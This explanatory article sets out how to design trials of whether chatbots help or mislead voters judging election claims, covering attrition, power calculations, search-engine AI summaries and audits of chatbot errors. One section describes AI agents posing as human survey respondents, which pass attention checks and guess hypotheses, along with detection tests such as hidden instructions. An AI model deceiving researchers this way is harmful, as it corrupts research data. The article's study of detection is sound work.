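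On the in-depth questions, BallotBot also roughly halved overconfidence, which Ash and colleagues define as being highly certain of a wrong answer. Of their results, this one comes closest to measuring misperceptions. They interpret it as evidence that people became better at judging their own performance. But wrong answers fell by 56% and overconfidence fell by 55%, so people may have been confidently wrong less often just because they were wrong less often. The chatbot didn't detectably change average confidence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how certain people were when they answered incorrectly.

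A week later, participants took a similar quiz without either source. The BallotBot group scored 0.3 percentage points lower than the guide group, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3.6 to +3.0 points, which rules out anything close to the original 13.7-point advantage on in-depth questions. If the researchers had decided beforehand that differences below 4 points were negligible, the two groups' scores would count as equivalent. Because this comparison is only with the guide, it doesn't show whether either group remembered more than voters who had read nothing.

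### Search engines that contain AI

Comparisons with search are becoming harder to interpret because search engines now show AI-generated answers. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of American queries that produced an AI summary rose from 42% to 67%. Voters checking a rumour often type a question, and in 2025 questions produced a summary 74% of the time in the seven countries that already had these summaries in 2024, including Britain and the United States.

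Many people in a search group may therefore read an AI's answer and little else. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew analysis in which users clicked a traditional result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used a month of browsing data from 900 Americans and found that they clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits.

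AI summaries in the control group's search results can hide a real difference between chatbots and ordinary search. Suppose a chatbot would lower belief in a false claim by 6 points more than a page of links would. If 67% of the control group sees an AI summary that works as well as the chatbot, only the other 33% contributes to the difference. The measured difference would then be 0.33 × 6, or about 2 points.

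In practice, search engines' AI summaries may be worse than chatbots at challenging false claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit with NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. The researchers put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. Chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. Traditional search results left the stories unchallenged more often than chatbots did, and AI summaries did so more often still. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and its users can't switch the feature off.

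The three kinds of answer could therefore affect belief differently. NPR measured the answers, not what readers believed afterwards. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment on readers, but its main outcome was attitudes.

Researchers can control what the search group sees by building their own search page. *Search or Chat?* (2026), a study of how people learn about debated topics, compared a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini with a custom search engine built on the Brave search service. In the Utah trial, one group could use a page that shows only links, another could use Google as it normally appears, and a third could use the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot with the links-only page would show the effect of replacing traditional search with a conversation, while comparing it with Google would show what voters gain or lose by switching today. The researcher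 should save every results page, because two voters who type the same question about postal ballots may not both get an AI summary.

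## Whether changes last, and who stays in the sample

Most trials collect the final belief rating within minutes of the conversation. A voter who now understands Utah's signature check will rate the false claim low, but so will one who only remembers that the chatbot called it false and will have forgotten that by the weekend. People usually vote days or weeks after looking something up, so researchers need to survey the same voters again to see how much of the six-point effect is left.

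A later survey, or wave, probably also reduces the temptation to answer politely, because participants haven't just finished talking to the chatbot. But a smaller effect in a later wave doesn't always mean that people forgot. In this invented example, the effect shrinks to two points for two different reasons:

| | Treatment group | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 31 | 37 | −6 |
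| A month later, if treated voters forget | 35 | 37 | −2 |
| A month later, if control voters learn | 31 | 33 | −2 |

In the last row, the treatment group remembered everything, but the control group caught up, perhaps because of a news story about signature checks. Researchers should therefore publish both groups' averages for every wave, as well as the difference between them.

### How much remains after weeks or months

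Results are mixed on whether the effects of ordinary fact-checks last. In experiments published in 2021, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, and could still detect most of the effects more than two weeks later. In 2022, John Carey and colleagues reported that fact-checks about COVID-19 reduced false beliefs in the United States, Britain and Canada, but that the improvement didn't last, even when people saw fact-checks repeatedly.

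*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, an assistant that favoured social media still had about 59% of its original effect after three weeks. Both trials measured attitudes, and changes in factual beliefs may fade faster or more slowly.

Researchers also can't tell from a single follow-up when the effect faded. If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every day and about 40% is left after a month, half of it was gone after roughly three weeks. But 60% of the effect might instead disappear within two days and the rest last for years. Researchers need at least two follow-ups to distinguish these patterns, and the difference matters a lot for someone who asks a chatbot a week before voting.

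*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence of a lasting effect on beliefs. Talking to GPT-4 Turbo reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect remained two months later. In 2026, *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The article's rules for excluding participants didn't match those in the published analysis. The researchers reported the problem themselves, and their reanalysis gave results of similar size. Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments, though it isn't clear whether these included a two-month follow-up.

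Researchers know much less about how long a false belief lasts when a chatbot creates it. They have to correct participants they have misled, as Costello and colleagues did after their chatbots argued for conspiracy theories. A later survey then measures the combined effect of the deception and the correction.

### An experiment before and after an election

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means rebutting a false claim before people read it in full. The Caltech-led team surveyed 5,432 registered American voters in the twelve days before the 2024 presidential election and interviewed 4,385 of them again the following week.

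1. Voters rated their agreement with election rumours, and their confidence in the vote count, from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each voter one of two topics: voting by non-citizens, or errors on the voter rolls, such as dead or 150-year-old voters. They also assigned about nine in ten voters to a chatbot and the rest to articles.
3. For the treatment group, the chatbot or articles rebutted two rumours on the assigned topic. For the control group, they covered making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. GPT-4o produced all the material, and the chatbot followed a script built around the same articles.
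4. Everyone read two real published articles promoting the rumours on their topic, then answered the questions again.

The table shows the effect of the treatment in points on the 0–10 scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the rumour on the assigned topic | −0.32 (−0.43 to −0.21) | −0.20 (−0.35 to −0.05) |
| Agreement with the rumour on the other topic | −0.48 (−0.65 to −0.31) | −0.44 (−0.71 to −0.16) |
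| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 (+0.09 to +0.24) | +0.08 (−0.06 to +0.21) |

Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the effect in the first row is a fall of about three points in the first wave and two in the second. Much of the immediate effect came from preventing a rise in agreement. On the trial's original scale, agreement rose by about 0.19 points in the control group after people read the articles promoting the rumours, and fell by about 0.13 in the treatment group. The intervals for the two waves overlap a lot, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the effect faded, if any did.

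All the rumours were false, and Linegar and colleagues report no ratings of true statements. They interpret the effect on the other topic as broader resistance to misinformation. But without ratings of true but unflattering statements, such as "Some voter rolls still list people who have died", the trial can't rule out that voters just became more dismissive of any criticism of elections.

After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the vote count rose by about one point relative to Democrats', roughly six times the treatment's immediate effect. The comparison between the treatment and control groups is still fair because both lived through the same election, but a shift that large can easily obscure a small effect.

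The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the articles. In a simple comparison, the articles reduced agreement with the assigned rumour by 0.61 points and the chatbot by 0.27. Only 624 voters were in the article condition, so the difference is uncertain, but it gives no sign that conversation helped. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4.5 changed opinions 52% more than reading a message it had written. Perhaps the scripted chatbot added little to its articles. Voters also had to leave the survey to use it, and 31% of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages.

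### When people who dislike the answer leave

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Suppose a conversation lowers belief in the Utah claim by 12 points among the half of voters who find the chatbot's answer convincing. The other half dislike the answer, don't change their minds, and sometimes close the survey:

| Treatment group | Started | Finished | Change in belief |
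|---|---|---|---|
| Found the answer convincing | 500 | 500 | −12 |
| Disliked the answer | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Suppose 1,000 voters talk to a chatbot, and belief in a false claim falls by 12 points among half of them and doesn't change among the other half. If 200 voters from the unchanged half then leave the trial, the average effect is −6 points among everyone who started, but (500 × −12) ÷ 800 = −7.5 points among those who finished. If nobody leaves the control group and its beliefs don't change, the trial overstates the effect by a quarter. Adjusting for voters' first ratings may not correct this, because the two halves could have started with identical beliefs.

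Researchers can first compare how many people finish in each group. Of the 8,093 voters whom Linegar and colleagues randomised, 5,431 completed the first survey, 67.9% of the control group and 66.3% of the treatment group. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. But even if completion rates are equal, the people who remain in each group may differ, because the treatment might drive away sceptics of the chatbot while the control chat bores a different set of people into leaving.

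Bounds show how much difference unequal dropout could make. In a method by the economist David Lee, researchers remove people from the group with more finishers until the completion rates match. Here, that meant removing about 2% of the control group. They do this twice, once choosing the people whose removal makes the estimated effect smallest and once choosing those whose removal makes it largest. The unadjusted estimate for the assigned rumour was −0.31, and the bounds were −0.48 and −0.14, so unequal dropout probably didn't create the effect. The method assumes that the treatment can make people leave but never makes anyone stay who would otherwise have left.

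Because 19% of participants missed the post-election survey, the researchers used multiple imputation, filling in the missing answers 30 times with plausible values based on each person's earlier answers. The estimated effect was −0.22 points, compared with −0.20 without imputation. This method works only if people who missed the survey resemble those who took it and had given similar earlier answers.

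Excluding people who barely engaged can make the treatment and control groups less comparable. In the trial by Linegar and colleagues, the immediate effect grew from −0.32 to −0.46 when they excluded these voters. The exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each group, since 71% of chatbot users in the control group sent at least three messages, compared with 67% in the treatment group. A safer method is to divide the effect before exclusions by the share of treated voters who engaged (roughly 70%), as in an encouragement design. This gives about −0.45, which suggests the exclusions caused little bias here, provided the conversation had no effect on people who barely engaged.

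Keeping voters in the sample is better than any of these corrections. If a voter quits the conversation, the researcher can still ask for the final rating and invite that voter to the follow-up. To measure how much the effect fades, the researcher should also recalculate the immediate effect using only the people who came back. Otherwise, the effect may seem to shrink just because the people it worked on didn't return.

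### Inattentive people and automated respondents

Many participants don't read closely. In the election experiment, about 65% passed one attention check, 53% passed another, and 37% passed both. Inattentive participants usually make a chatbot look less effective because they give much the same answers whatever it wrote. Researchers who want to exclude them should use attention checks that come before the conversation.

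Automated respondents, AI programs that complete surveys while posing as people, can distort results more misleadingly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. He also ran it through an experiment on whether Americans are more willing to attack a non-democracy than a democracy. It identified the hypothesis at least 84% of the time, and its answers showed an effect about 24 points larger than an earlier study had found in people. In an experiment on welfare, the effect was only about three points larger than in people.

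Suppose 5% of participants in each group of the Utah trial are automated, and the chatbot truly lowers people's belief by 6 points. If the automated respondents guess the hypothesis and lower their ratings by 40 points after the debunking conversation, the reported fall is

0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 40 = 7.7 points

If AI respondents rate the claim near zero from the start, because the model already has information about how Utah checks ballots, their ratings can't fall much, and the reported fall is only about 5.7 points. A program that stores its earlier answers could also make an effect seem to last longer, because it wouldn't lose those answers over time.

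Researchers disagree about how common such programs are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining a credible account on a survey platform for months. One of them works for the platform Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific also funded a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Westwood noted that outside researchers can't check Prolific's detection tool.

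Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, because they also tested 211 people in person. They picked the five detection tests that caught AI agents most reliably while rarely flagging real people. The table shows the share of respondents who failed at least one of these tests.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
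|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The choice of platform clearly matters, but these figures only approximate the share of automated respondents. Some real people fail by pasting text or looking up answers, and each platform supplied only 76 to 205 respondents.

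The most effective of the five tests measured how people typed, for example whether the rhythm was unnaturally fast or even. The others were tasks that are easy for AI but nearly impossible for people, two kinds of hidden instruction that only a program would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA. Commercial AI agents given simple instructions always failed at least one test. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several tests and changing them often. In a chatbot trial, the researcher should run the tests before randomisation, because different conversations may lead people to type differently.

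These tests may miss people who let an AI write only some of their answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI tools in some of their survey work. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. A trial participant who pastes in AI-written replies may just be passing messages between two chatbots and barely reading them. In trials where people describe their own beliefs, an AI may even have written the claim that the researchers test.

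Fraud without AI is also a problem. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, one investigation found that apparent bots were people in other countries who took surveys for money. Such people might pass every AI test without being Utah voters. Westwood suggests recruiting by post or from official voter lists, which makes both kinds of fraud harder.

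### Paid participants and voters who choose to ask

Even if every participant is a real and attentive voter, a trial that pays people to chat estimates the effect on people who may never have asked a chatbot about elections. A sample that matches registered voters includes many who rarely follow politics. Suppose the conversation lowers belief by 8 points among voters with little interest in politics, who know less to begin with, and by 3 points among the rest:

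| | Little interest | More interest | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid sample | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 points |
| Voters who would ask anyway | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 points |

Researchers can reweight the sample if they know how paid participants differ from voters who consult chatbots on their own. But weights for age, party and political interest don't account for why someone asked. A voter who wants to know whether her ballot will count may read the answer more carefully, and remember it longer, than someone who was paid to discuss the subject. She also chooses the question and the chatbot, and can stop after one sentence.

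In the British experiments, participants earned their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average. This suggests that some of them found the conversation interesting, although they had already signed up for a study.

A paid trial also can't show how many voters would start such a conversation. If only the 8% of American adults who use chatbots for election information had one, and their belief fell by 4 points, average belief across all adults would fall by about 0.3 points.

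Before randomising, the researcher could ask voters whether they would use a chatbot to check a claim about postal ballots, then report the effect separately for those who say yes. Asking what they have used a chatbot for in the past month would probably be a better guide.

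## A trial design worked through with numbers

So far, the Utah trial has 2,000 voters, two groups and one false claim. To show whether an ordinary chatbot makes voters better or worse at judging claims about postal voting, it needs a search group, a full set of statements and several times as many voters.

The main estimand is the effect of assignment on discernment, or how well voters tell true statements from false ones. It compares registered Utah voters assigned to check statements with a chatbot with those assigned to chat about cooking, regardless of what they actually did with the chatbot. A separate comparison replaces the cooking chat with a search engine to measure what voters gain or lose by switching from a search engine to a chatbot.

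### The specification

| Part | What the researcher does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Invites a random sample from the voter list by post | Makes fraud harder |
| Chatbot group | Provides one dated version of a popular chatbot, with web search and no added instructions | Voters normally use a chatbot that nobody has told to persuade them |
| Search group | Provides Google as it normally appears and saves every results page | Many voters would otherwise use it |
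| Unrelated chat | Provides the same chatbot for a chat about cooking | It takes the same time but teaches nothing about voting |
| Battery | Writes 40 true and 40 false statements, half of each unflattering to postal voting | Separates learning from general doubt and from a warmer view of postal voting |
| Items per voter | Draws six true and six false statements for each voter | Nobody would rate 80 carefully |
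| Task | Gives voters ten minutes to check any of their 12 statements, in their own words | The answer often depends on how a voter asks |
| Belief question | Asks "true, false or don't know", then how certain, from 50% to 100% | Separates guesses from convictions |
| Trust | Asks beforehand how many of ten questions on election rules the chatbot would get right | An unwelcome answer can lower trust afterwards |
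| Transcripts | Has coders who can't see the ratings record which items came up and what the chatbot answered | Shows whether voters got the information at all |
| Follow-up | Asks everyone again after one week and four weeks, including people who quit the task | A single follow-up can't show when an effect faded |
| Correction | Corrects some items at once and the rest after four weeks | Explained below |

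The cooking chat closely resembles the control condition in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), where participants used the same chat interface as everyone else to discuss neutral topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. In the Utah trial, all three groups also reread their 12 statements just before the task, because repetition alone can raise belief.

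Some persuasion trials set a minimum length for the conversation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* required at least three exchanges. The Utah trial has no minimum, because a voter may finish looking up a claim with one question.

Voters in this trial judge one statement at a time. The question that suited a single claim showed them both versions and asked which was more likely. That format removes the tendency to agree, but it also hides general doubt, because a voter who distrusts everything can't reject both versions. When voters judge statements separately, the tendency to agree raises ratings of true and false items alike, so it largely cancels out in discernment.

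The researcher can screen out automated respondents before the task as Costello and colleagues did, first with a CAPTCHA and then with a language model that flags incoherent, low-effort or apparently AI-written answers. Two people could each code the same 200 transcripts. A language model could then code the rest if it agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other.

Correcting false beliefs conflicts with measuring how long they last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants received a debriefing straight after their final ratings. If the Utah researcher corrected every item at that point, the follow-up would partly measure how well voters remembered the correction. But the researcher shouldn't leave voters believing a wrong deadline for a month. At the end of the first session, the researcher therefore corrects any item that could cause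 someone to lose their vote, in all three groups, and drops those items from the follow-up score. The first session takes place six weeks before ballots are due, so the remaining corrections, which also go to people who skipped the follow-up, arrive two weeks before the due date.

The original Utah claim also has to come out of the follow-up, because telling voters that they must sign the envelope hints that somebody checks the signature.

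### Asking for beliefs before the conversation

If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first leaves 51% of the variance in the final ratings, so the trial needs about half as many voters as it would without first ratings.

Researchers long avoided asking participants beforehand because they feared that the first question would change the result. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared the designs in six studies. Asking beforehand tended to give the same results with much more precision.

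In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) repeated the test on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in six experiments, two of which, chosen at random, had no earlier measurement. Effects were 20% smaller, on average, when people had answered before (95% interval: 11.5% to 28.5%). In the three experiments that gave different treatments to different people, as the Utah trial does, the earlier measurement cut standard errors by 31% to 48%. Neither the amount of survey content between the two measurements nor how often people took surveys made much difference.

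The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed. These people may have tried to stay consistent, but the treatment affected how many people reported this correctly, so Jordan and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. The researchers still recommend measuring beforehand in most cases. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the paper, recommends it in the abstract for "many" applications.

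All six experiments measured opinions on policies such as foreign aid, and the shrinkage could be different for factual beliefs. If it is the same, a two-point effect in Utah would appear as 1.6 points. The researcher would then need about 1,250 voters per group, compared with 800 if there were no shrinkage and 1,570 without first ratings. First ratings would therefore reduce the sample by a fifth instead of a half. The reduction would disappear if the shrinkage reached 1 − √0.51, or 28.6%, which is almost exactly the upper end of Jordan and colleagues' interval. First ratings are probably still worth having, but the estimated effect may be somewhat too small.

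Giving every voter both the election chat and the cooking chat, in random order, would seem to save even more people. The problem is that voters who have learnt how Utah checks ballots still know it while they chat about cooking. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that averaging the two periods gives

true effect + ½ × carryover gap

The carryover gap is the average lingering effect of doing the control task first, minus the average lingering effect of getting the treatment first. Suppose the chatbot lowers belief in a false claim by 6 points, none of that effect fades, and the control task has no lingering effect. The gap is then 0 − (−6) = 6, and half of it is added to the true effect, so the trial's estimate is −6 + 3 = −3 points. Testing for carryover and averaging the two orders only if none is detected doesn't solve this, because the test often misses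 a gap large enough to matter.

### How many voters

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group = 15.7 × variance ÷ effect²

For the trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level if the effect is real, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error of the difference between two groups of n people each is √(2 × variance ÷ n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × variance ÷ effect², or about 15.7 × variance ÷ effect².

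*Power Rules* (Rainey, 2025) uses 2.5 standard errors instead of 2.8, which corresponds to testing for an effect in one direction only. The constant would then be 12.5. The paper also shows how to predict the standard error from a pilot study. The Utah researcher should get the variance and the correlation from a pilot study too.

Suppose that voters' discernment scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so the variance is 400, or 204 after adjustment for first scores.

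| Aim | Calculation | Voters per group |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 2 points, without first ratings | 15.7 × 400 ÷ 2² | 1,570 |
| The same, with first ratings | 15.7 × 204 ÷ 2² | 800 |
| The same, if first ratings shrink the effect to 1.6 points | 15.7 × 204 ÷ 1.6² | 1,250 |
| Detect a party difference of 2 points (effects of 3 and 1) | 4 × 800 | 3,200 |
| Detect a party difference of 1 point (effects of 2.5 and 1.5) | 16 × 800 | 12,800 |
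| Show that chatbot and search are within 1 point of each other | 21 × 204 ÷ 1² | 4,300 |
| Detect 0.8 points after four weeks, with a correlation of 0.6 | 15.7 × 256 ÷ 0.8² | 6,280 who return |

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the multiples of 4 and 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With equal numbers from each party, each party's effect is estimated from half the sample, which doubles the variance of the estimate. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average effect. Detecting a difference as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half that size takes 16 times as many.

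A trial with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for a party difference half that size. When such a trial finds a significant difference, the estimate is on average more than three times the true difference. With 800 voters per group, the trial could detect a very large party difference, such as the chatbot helping one party by 4 points and the other not at all. But *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that differences in effect between subgroups are often modest. Utah also has far more Republicans than Democrats. With a three-to-one split, the researcher would need a third more people than with equal numbers.

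Showing equivalence takes a large sample because the whole interval has to fit inside the zone of negligible differences. With a zone of ±1 point and a 95% interval, the estimate must fall within 1 − 1.96 × SE points of zero, where SE is the standard error. For an 80% chance of that, SE can be at most 1 ÷ 3.24, which makes the constant in the sample-size formula 2 × 3.24² ≈ 21. This assumes the two tools are exactly equal. If the true difference were half a point, the trial would need about 12,800 voters per group.

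A reasonable compromise is 10,000 voters, with 4,300 each in the chatbot and search groups and 1,400 chatting about cooking. The cooking group can be smaller because the trial doesn't need to measure the chatbot's effect compared with no information as precisely. This trial could detect an effect of about 1.2 points compared with the cooking group, and a party difference of about 2.5 points if the sample had equal numbers from each party. If 80% of voters returned after four weeks, it could detect an effect of about 1.5 points, so it would probably miss a two-point effect that had faded to 0.8.

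These figures apply only to the 80 chosen statements. If the chatbot's effect varies between statements with a standard deviation of 4 points, the smallest detectable effect for postal-voting claims in general rises from 1.2 to about 2.8 points, because the chosen statements are only a sample of those claims. Adding statements would then lower the smallest detectable effect more than adding voters would.

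### Auditing the chatbot before the trial

An average over all 80 items could hide harm on the few that the chatbot gets wrong. The transcripts would show which voters received wrong answers and which received right ones, but a comparison of the two groups wouldn't be randomised, because voters help determine which answers they get.

The experiment by DeVerna and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. One group had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, while another could click to reveal them. In the second group, people were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they chose to look than when they chose not to. The same fact-checks had no significant effect on people who had to see them, so they probably didn't cause this difference. People who clicked were probably different to begin with, or clicked on headlines they already found plausible.

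DeVerna and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate exploratory analysis. They compared people who had to see the fact-checks with the control group, and sorted the headlines by what ChatGPT said about them, which was the same for every participant. Conversations vary, so the Utah researcher has to establish the chatbot's usual answer beforehand:

1. Write 200 candidate statements and check each against Utah's election rules and records.
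2. Ask the chatbot about each one 20 times, using five wordings four times each, always in a new conversation.
3. Label a statement "usually right" if at least 15 of the 20 answers are correct, and "often wrong" if at least 10 are incorrect. Leave out the rest.
4. Choose 32 true and 32 false statements that the chatbot usually gets right, and eight of each that it often gets wrong. Publish the labels before recruiting anyone.

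Each voter then rates ten statements with the first label and two with the second. Voters in the cooking group rate the same kinds of statements but never ask the chatbot about them. Chance alone determines which group a voter is in, so comparing the groups within each label is as sound as the main comparison. The researcher should repeat the audit during and after the trial, because web search can change the chatbot's answers even if the model stays the same.

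If statements the chatbot often gets wrong are 10% of the candidate statements but 20% of the battery, they should count for only 10% of the overall average. Deliberately including extra ones gives a better estimate of how the chatbot's errors affect voters' beliefs.

A label describes only how the chatbot tends to answer, so the measured effect will be much smaller than the effect of reading a wrong answer. Suppose half the voters check a particular statement, the chatbot gets it wrong in 70% of those conversations, and every answer moves belief 10 points in the direction the chatbot argues. The average voter then moves 0.5 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10) = 2 points away from the truth. This average is the right measure of the harm done by giving voters this chatbot for this task.

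### The regression and four possible results

The main analysis is a regression with one row for each voter's final rating of each item:

final rating = a + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × search + g × true + d₁ × (chatbot × true) + d₂ × (search × true) + k × first rating + error

"Chatbot", "search" and "true" are each 1 or 0. The first rating is measured from the average first rating of true or false items, whichever applies, to keep the other coefficients easy to interpret. The main result is d₁, the chatbot's effect on discernment compared with the cooking chat. The difference d₁ − d₂ compares the chatbot with search. The average of the chatbot's effects on true and false items, b₁ + d₁ ÷ 2, shows whether voters became more or less willing to believe statements in general. The standard errors again allow for correlated ratings.

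The researcher then runs the regression separately for each label. The table shows four possible results, all invented, as changes in belief compared with the cooking group. In the last column, the items that the chatbot often gets wrong have a weight of 10%.

| Invented result | False items, usually right | True items, usually right | False items, often wrong | True items, often wrong | Effect on discernment |
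|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgement | −3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +4.5 |
| General doubt | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| General credulity | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Adoption of the chatbot's errors | −3 | +2 | +3 | −2 | +4.0 |

General doubt and general credulity are easy to recognise because all four changes are in the same direction and discernment does not change. Better judgement and adoption of errors look almost identical in the last column because voters learn from the chatbot's correct answers in both cases. The "often wrong" columns show whether they also believe its incorrect ones. In the bottom row, the chatbot improves discernment overall but lowers it by 5 points on the items it often gets wrong.

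The 95% margin of error on that 5-point fall would be a little over ±4 points for similar claims, because the trial has only eight true and eight false items and the effects vary between items by 4 points. If search raised discernment by 2 points on the same items in the search group, voters who switched from Google to the chatbot would lose 7 points of discernment on them.

Real results will probably be mixtures. Suppose belief falls by 4 points for false items and by 1 point for true ones. Discernment has then risen by 3 points and general willingness to believe has fallen by 2.5, so voters have learnt something and become warier. Ratings could also rise for statements favourable to postal voting and fall for unfavourable ones, whether or not the statements are true. These changes would cancel out in the table, so the researcher should also compare favourable and unfavourable items.

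### Trade-offs that remain

The list of statements makes the task somewhat artificial, because outside a trial voters ask about whatever is worrying them, which may not be on the list. But if voters in the trial could ask about anything, most of the 80 statements would rarely come up, and the trial would need far more people to detect any effect.

The audit excludes the newest rumours because somebody has to establish whether each statement is true and then collect 20 answers about it. A story that appears three days before the election comes too late for this, but chatbots seem most likely to repeat such stories. The researcher could add a few new claims each day, but would have less time to check them and might later have to change the answer key.

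Keeping the chatbot on one version throughout the trial makes it clear what voters received, but the app on their phones may have a newer model and remember their earlier conversations. Using the app itself would be more realistic, but the company could change it partway through the trial. In either case, voters may be using a different model by the time the results appear. The researcher can repeat the audit on the new model in a day or two, but would need another trial to find out whether voters believe what it tells them.

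First ratings reduce the number of voters needed but may shrink the effect, and the trial can't measure by how much. Even if a random quarter of the 10,000 voters skipped the first ratings, comparing them with the rest would reliably detect a distortion only if it were nearly 4 points or more. The likely distortion is about 0.4 points.

Recruitment is the main practical limit. If one letter in 20 produced a participant, recruiting 10,000 voters would take 200,000 letters. A national online panel would be cheaper, but each statement would then have to be true in every state or false in every state, and many of the rules that chatbots get wrong apply in only one.
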